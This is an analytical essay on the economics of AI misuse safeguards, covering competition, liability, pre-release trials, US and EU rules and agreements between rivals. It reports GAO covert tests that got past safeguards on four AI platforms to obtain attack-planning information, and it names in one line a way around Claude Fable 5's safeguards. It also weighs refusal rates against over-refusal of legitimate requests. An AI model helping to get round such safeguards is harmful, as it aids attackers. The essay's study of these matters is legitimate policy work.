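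Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause even when none of its commitments about competitors applies. But the pause isn't a permanent commitment. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December, so it can presumably resume releases whenever it considers its classifiers good enough.

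How much misuse the pause prevents depends on which other models attackers can use. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. The pause therefore mainly keeps attackers from abilities that only Anthropic's unreleased models have. It is too early to tell whether other developers will also pause or use the delay to catch up.

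### Four platforms under covert test

A developer can apply a clause about "comparable safeguards" only if it knows how well its rivals' safeguards work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most used AI platforms in spring 2026: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, so readers can't tell which result belongs to which company.

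GAO needed less than 12 hours on each of the four platforms to get information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Safeguards responded on every platform, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO circumvented them each time. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was usable. Company officials generally told GAO they would continue to improve safety.

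These results show that a determined user can get past the safeguards of all four companies. Hours of effort and a suspended account may still put off opportunistic misusers.

GAO's tests couldn't be used to rank the companies even if GAO had named them instead of labeling them with letters. Each platform faced only one scenario, and the two scenarios may not be equally difficult. One success is also weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. If a tester could get past one platform's safeguards every time and another's half the time, a single test of each would still have a 50% chance of giving the same result for both.

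The tests provide even less evidence about the effect of competition, since all four companies have rivals. Their safeguards may have failed because commercial pressure led the companies to spend too little on them, or because nobody yet knows how to build reliable ones. If the second explanation is right, a monopolist's safeguards would fail too.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A better comparison would give every platform the same requests many times and measure how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. The refusal rate for harmful requests is misleading on its own, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

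Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of every million requests are harmful. A strict developer refuses 95% of harmful requests and 8% of legitimate ones, while a lenient developer refuses 80% and 1%. The strict developer stops 150 more harmful requests but turns away about 70,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 470 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could easily be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about biological weapons, but probably not if they were about spam. So two developers can have very different refusal rates without either being careless, if their customers ask for different things or if they weigh the harms differently.

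Amodei's account suggests that products differ in this way. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Neither remark shows how many legitimate requests the company refuses for each dangerous one it stops, or whether a more lenient rival would have stopped the same attempts.

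### Do customers want safer products?

According to Amodei, rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. That would be pointless unless some customers wanted fewer refusals, so his account supports the view that the temptation to loosen safeguards comes largely from legitimate customers. However, Amodei is not a neutral source, and he gave no figures for lost sales.

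Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies often become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says that customers sometimes have a similar effect, but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Recruitment plausibly rewards caution more than sales do, because a researcher deciding where to work doesn't suffer from refused requests and may admire strict safeguards that would irritate a customer. But recruitment puts pressure only on companies that want to hire the same people, and it may have little effect on a developer in another country.

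Even by Amodei's account, caution costs money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make one generally available until June. Amodei counts the delay among nine decisions that hurt the company commercially, and thinks Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Restricted access may have had business benefits that offset some of the loss, but Amodei doesn't suggest that customers rewarded the delay enough to make it profitable.

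Investors reacted well to the November announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little or would prevent an expensive accident. But rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have affected the price, and shareholders' views are a poor guide to what customers want.

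Customers' preferences about safeguards probably depend on whether misuse would hurt them. A bank that offers a chatbot to the public has reason to want strict safeguards, because if someone used the chatbot to plan a crime, it would embarrass the bank as well as the developer. A biologist who uses the model alone mostly experiences safeguards as refused requests. Sales records from before and after a developer changed its safeguards, but not its model or price, would show how many customers of each kind it gained or lost.

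## Liability, common rules and agreements between rivals

If customers only sometimes reward caution and a developer may drop its promises when a rival is careless, developers need other reasons to prevent misuse. Governments can make developers pay for harm or set rules for all of them, and developers can agree on safeguards among themselves. Several of these remedies have different effects when there are two developers than when there is one.

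### Making developers pay

In the earlier worked example, every seller restricted its model once it had to pay more than about 1.3 for each unit of misuse. Courts would struggle to impose such a payment reliably, partly because a victim has to show which seller's model the attacker used.

California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman who blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy couldn't find out which company had made it. The court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The same rule for AI would compensate victims, but it would weaken the incentive to be careful. If a monopolist prevents $10 million of harm by its customers, its payments fall by the full $10 million. If a developer with half the market does the same, its payments fall by only $5 million, because its rival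 would have paid the rest. With four equal developers, the saving is $2.5 million.

With good records, each developer could pay for its own customers' misuse instead. A law could require developers to keep such records, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. But fraud often goes undetected for longer than the 30 days that Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic, and nobody has records of what an attacker does with downloaded weights.

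Some harm involves several developers. Suppose attackers use one company's model to find software flaws and another's to write the exploits, and the attacks do $12 million of harm a year. Either company could stop them by spending $8 million on safeguards. A single company that sold both models would spend the money, since it would otherwise pay $12 million. Two companies that split the damages equally would pay $6 million each, so neither would spend $8 million. Letting the victim collect everything from either company doesn't help if that company can then recover half from the other. A court could make whichever company could have prevented the attacks more cheaply pay for all the harm, but it would have to know what safeguards cost. It may also want to leave part of the loss with a bank that neglected its software, although Gans found that making the bank pay for everything can lead attackers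 to hurry.

A developer also can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose each unprotected model has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and safeguards that remove the danger cost $400 million a year. For each model, the safeguards would prevent an average of $1 billion in damage a year. A monopolist worth $60 billion would lose an average of $600 million a year without them, so it buys them. Two rivals worth $20 billion each would lose an average of only $200 million a year each, so neither does. Their smaller assets explain the difference, since two rivals worth $60 billion each would both buy safeguards. But competition tends to reduce profits, so liability for catastrophes probably works less well in a competitive market.

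Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine this limit by assuming that a single developer never pays more than its sales revenue. Making the developer pay after the harm then doesn't produce the best outcome, even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. They suggest that compulsory insurance would work better. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge a developer without safeguards about $1 billion a year, which would make the $400 million of safeguards worth buying. But insurers would have to be willing to sell such a policy, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate cover.

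### A trial before release

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm its model causes will release too early if it underestimates the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore study a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. In the first of two periods, the developer can release its model to everyone or test it on a limited number of people. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. In the second period, the developer releases the model to everyone or withdraws it.

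As an invented example, suppose each user pays $100 for the model, which is what it is worth to them. The regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be harmless or to do $300 of harm to other people per user. Expected harm is therefore $150 per user, so an immediate full release would cost society an expected $50 per user in the first period. A trial has the same expected cost per participant, but it may show that the model is safe to sell to everybody.

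Guerreiro and colleagues derive the best size for the trial. If the two periods count equally, and only a trial on the whole population is certain to reveal anything, the best share of the population to include is

$$m=(\alpha\Lambda)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

as long as this is below 100%. Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower if small trials reveal more. $\Lambda$ is the expected gain per person from learning the truth, divided by the expected loss per participant. For the regulator, the gain is $50 (a 50% chance of a model worth $100) and the loss is $50, so $\Lambda$ is 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the trial should include 25% of the population, and it has a 50% chance of revealing the truth.

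Now suppose the developer believes the chance of harm is only 20%. If it has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to pay $60 per user and releases the model to everyone at once. The regulator could instead charge a tax of $150 per user in advance, equal to the harm the regulator expects. The developer would then lose $50 per participant, just as society does. But the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, so it expects to gain $80 per person from learning whether it is. Its $\Lambda$ is 1.6, and it runs a trial on 64% of the population.

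A tax of $180 would bring this developer's trial down to 25%, but it would make a developer that shared the regulator's view run a trial on only about 10%. The right tax depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers doesn't help, because an optimistic one would pretend to be worried to pay the lower tax.

| Policy in the first period | Trial size if the developer sees a 20% risk | Trial size if it sees a 50% risk |
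|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for actual harm | 100% | 25% |
| Tax of $150 per user | 64% | 25% |
| Tax of $180 per user | 25% | 10% |
| Regulator limits the trial to 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last row is the first stage of the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. The regulator allows full release if its own estimate of the harm is low enough, and otherwise limits the trial. Both developers want a larger trial than the limit allows, so both use the whole 25%, and the regulator doesn't need to know what either believes. In the second stage, the regulator approves the model if the trial has shown it to be harmless. If the trial has shown harm or revealed nothing, the regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model. A tax can achieve the same result only if it rises sharply when a developer exceeds the limit, so it would effectively be a limit too.

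Guerreiro and colleagues still expect liability for actual harm to work well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators, the two roughly agree, and courts can trace and collect damages. The last condition rarely holds for misuse of frontier models.

Misuse is also hard to measure in a trial. Suppose 200 people in a million would use a model for a serious attack. A trial on 250,000 people chosen at random would include about 50 of them, but a trial on 150 vetted companies would almost certainly include none. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of such a trial, but its participants were there to repair software. It could therefore show what the model could do, but very little about what criminals would do with it. Experts hired to attack the safeguards would probably reveal more about misuse than ordinary testers.

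If a release can't be reversed, as with open weights, the regulator in the model either permits or forbids it. A developer could still offer its AI model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after a successful trial. Moonshot sold hosted access for 11 or 12 days before publishing the weights, which would be a very short trial.

The paper models only one developer. If there were two and only one were limited, its impatient customers would go to the other, and so would any misusers. A limit on both would also remove the reward for releasing first, which caused the race in the game by Choi and colleagues. If the two models shared the same dangers, the regulator could split the 25% between them, because each trial would give information about both.

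### Minimum standards

A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such a rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. They consider a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

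In the simplest case, revenue equals the final safety level, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, safety is 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. If a rule requires the specialist alone to ensure a safety level of 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that level without the rule. The developer invests nothing because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even without help, so the specialist provides all of the safety. The developer's earnings rise to 0.245, and the specialist's fall to about 0.005.

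By the same formulas, a weaker minimum of 0.38 lowers safety further, to 0.38. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer does better by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety in this way.

Rules that bind both companies can leave both better off. Suppose the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1. Safety doubles to 1, and each company earns 0.25. Neither would have done this on its own, because each pays for its own effort but gets only half of the revenue it creates. If they had only promised each other to invest more, the specialist would have been tempted to break its promise once the developer had invested. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes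 ask for regulation.

These results depend on customers paying more for safety. That assumption is realistic for errors in a medical product, but less so for misuse, where many customers want fewer checks. If safeguards against misuse brought in no revenue, the developer would invest nothing in them even without a rule, so a rule on the specialist could not reduce the developer's investment. But rules on both companies would cost them money rather than raise their profits.

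The developer and the specialist are also partners, not rivals. When a rule binds only one of several rivals, misusers can switch to another. In the earlier example with identical models, restricting one of two sellers cut misuse only from 0.20 to 0.184, while restricting both cut it to 0.04. How much a minimum standard achieves therefore depends largely on the most lenient seller that misusers can reach.

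### What US officials did in the summer of 2026

In May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues described the United States as relying mainly on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Within weeks, officials had stopped access to two released models and delayed the public release of another.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also requires officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and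 can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this earlier release to partners, not from public release as PPC Land reported, so officials may see a model long before the public does.

The same section bars using the order to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Other sections require the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access to Mythos mostly left out these kinds of defender.

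Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details, but it understood the concern to be a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively attributed the report of this technique to Amazon and called the government's decision arbitrary.

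Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If that is right, the directive prevented little misuse, because an attacker could use GPT-5.5 instead. The same directive against a monopolist would have prevented much more, because attackers would have had no comparable model to use. But Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, and the government did not give Anthropic a written account of the evidence.

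The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic had made four commitments to the government, including access to its models for evaluation before release.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and started with a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company objected to such a process because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The preview began on 26 June, and the government cleared a broad release on 8 July.

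Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, disputes this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but two episodes don't show what would happen to a company that refused.

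The legal basis for a mandatory system is uncertain. Just Security argued that it would need a new law or some existing statutory power, and that courts would otherwise quickly block it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review called export-control rules a strained fit, and noted that in May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

The framework is also secret. Officials reportedly completed it in early August but didn't publish it, which De Mooy (2026) criticised in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Secrecy matters for competition because a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, as the Center for American Progress warns. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, a long time in a market where the lead changes within weeks.

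Under a voluntary system, a developer that gives officials 30 days with its model before release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If both have to wait, neither gains an advantage. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Such a statute would still not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

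### The duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but doesn't require approval before release. Developers must evaluate their models, including by having testers attack them, and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

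| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a hacking threshold set by the National Security Agency | Presumed for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations; the Commission can add others |
| Misuse covered | Mainly cyberattacks | Systemic risks, including cyberattacks and help with weapons |
| Before release | Developer may offer the government access | Developer must assess and reduce the risks itself |
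| Penalty | None in the order | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act also covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. This comes closer to a common rule for rivals than the American framework does. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but that wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

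Guerreiro and colleagues compare Europe's approach to their own two-stage policy because the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. But joining a sandbox is optional, and sandboxes mainly serve companies that build particular applications. A frontier developer in Europe therefore still decides when its model is ready, though it may have to defend that decision later. The Commission negotiated an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos and confirmed it on 1 June, according to PPC Land.

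### Agreements between rivals

In principle, two developers could promise each other to keep strict safeguards without waiting for a law, which would remove each one's fear of losing customers to the other. But companies that agree on one thing may go on to agree on others, such as prices.

In the earlier example, the effect of an agreement between rivals depends heavily on what they agree about. The table assumes two identical sellers who face no liability. Users' gain is the model's value to legitimate users, minus friction and the price.

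| Agreement | Price | Users' gain | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| On safeguards only | 0 | 0.405 | 0.040 |
| On price only | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| On safeguards and price | 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.022 |

If the two sellers agree only on safeguards, they get about 90% of the reduction in misuse that they would get by also fixing the price. Adding the price agreement takes away three-quarters of legitimate users' remaining gain. But a price agreement alone also halves misuse, so a cartel could truthfully claim to improve safety. That agreement would also be the most profitable of the three, because sellers who fix the price earn more without safeguards than with them.

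An agreement on safeguards can still hurt customers if the products differ. Developers now compete partly by refusing fewer legitimate requests, and a joint standard would weaken that competition. Joint delays are harder to judge. In the game by Choi and colleagues, two developers caught in a race would both have earned more by waiting. The delay that prevents a dangerous race therefore also raises profits, and a court can't tell from higher profits alone which purpose the companies had. Fewer releases could also keep prices up, because new models have often arrived with lower prices.

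American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is unsafe. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition was harmful.

Customers who sued developers over a joint slowdown would first have to prove that the companies had agreed to it. Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because several leaders can independently conclude that AI is moving too fast. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the companies had privately exchanged release dates or made their delays conditional on each other's.

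Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

Developers can already improve their own safeguards, and sharing a newly discovered jailbreak probably carries little antitrust risk. Regulators could confirm this in guidance without legalising anything else. But guidance may not be enough for a joint promise to delay a release, because the delay restricts what customers can buy. If such a delay is worth having, a government could order it for all developers. Developers would then not need to negotiate with each other, and officials could write the order so that it doesn't cover prices.

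A private agreement would also be hard to maintain because, as in the earlier example, either seller would gain by dropping its safeguards while the other kept them. The sellers would need a way to check each other's safeguards, preferably through an outside auditor who kept each seller's commercial plans confidential.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Large developers may welcome rules that small competitors can't afford. A compliance bill of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. Guerreiro and colleagues list regulatory capture and high compliance costs among the dangers of regulating AI. In the example by Laufer and colleagues, the weak rule on the specialist raised the large developer's earnings by almost a third and nearly wiped out the specialist's.

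If a rule drove out the second seller, users could lose more than the public gained. In the earlier example, moving from two restricted sellers to one cuts misuse from 0.040 to 0.022 but gives legitimate users about a quarter less value. That would be worthwhile if the misuse involved weapons of mass destruction, but not if it were spam.

The usual answer is to apply strict rules only to the most dangerous models. Anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it too, and a start-up that adapts an existing model would have much lighter duties. The US order identifies the most dangerous models by measuring hacking ability, while the EU mostly uses computing power, which is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger. Neither approach depends on company size, so a small developer with a very dangerous model would face the same rules as a large one.

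This answers much of the objection, but a model just below the threshold may still be good enough for many crimes, and a start-up that wants to catch up with the leaders will eventually have to cross it. Governments could make the threshold easier to cross by paying for some of the tests and publishing the requirements in advance. The secret American framework makes it harder, because a newcomer can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen, while companies already working with officials have a better idea of what to expect.
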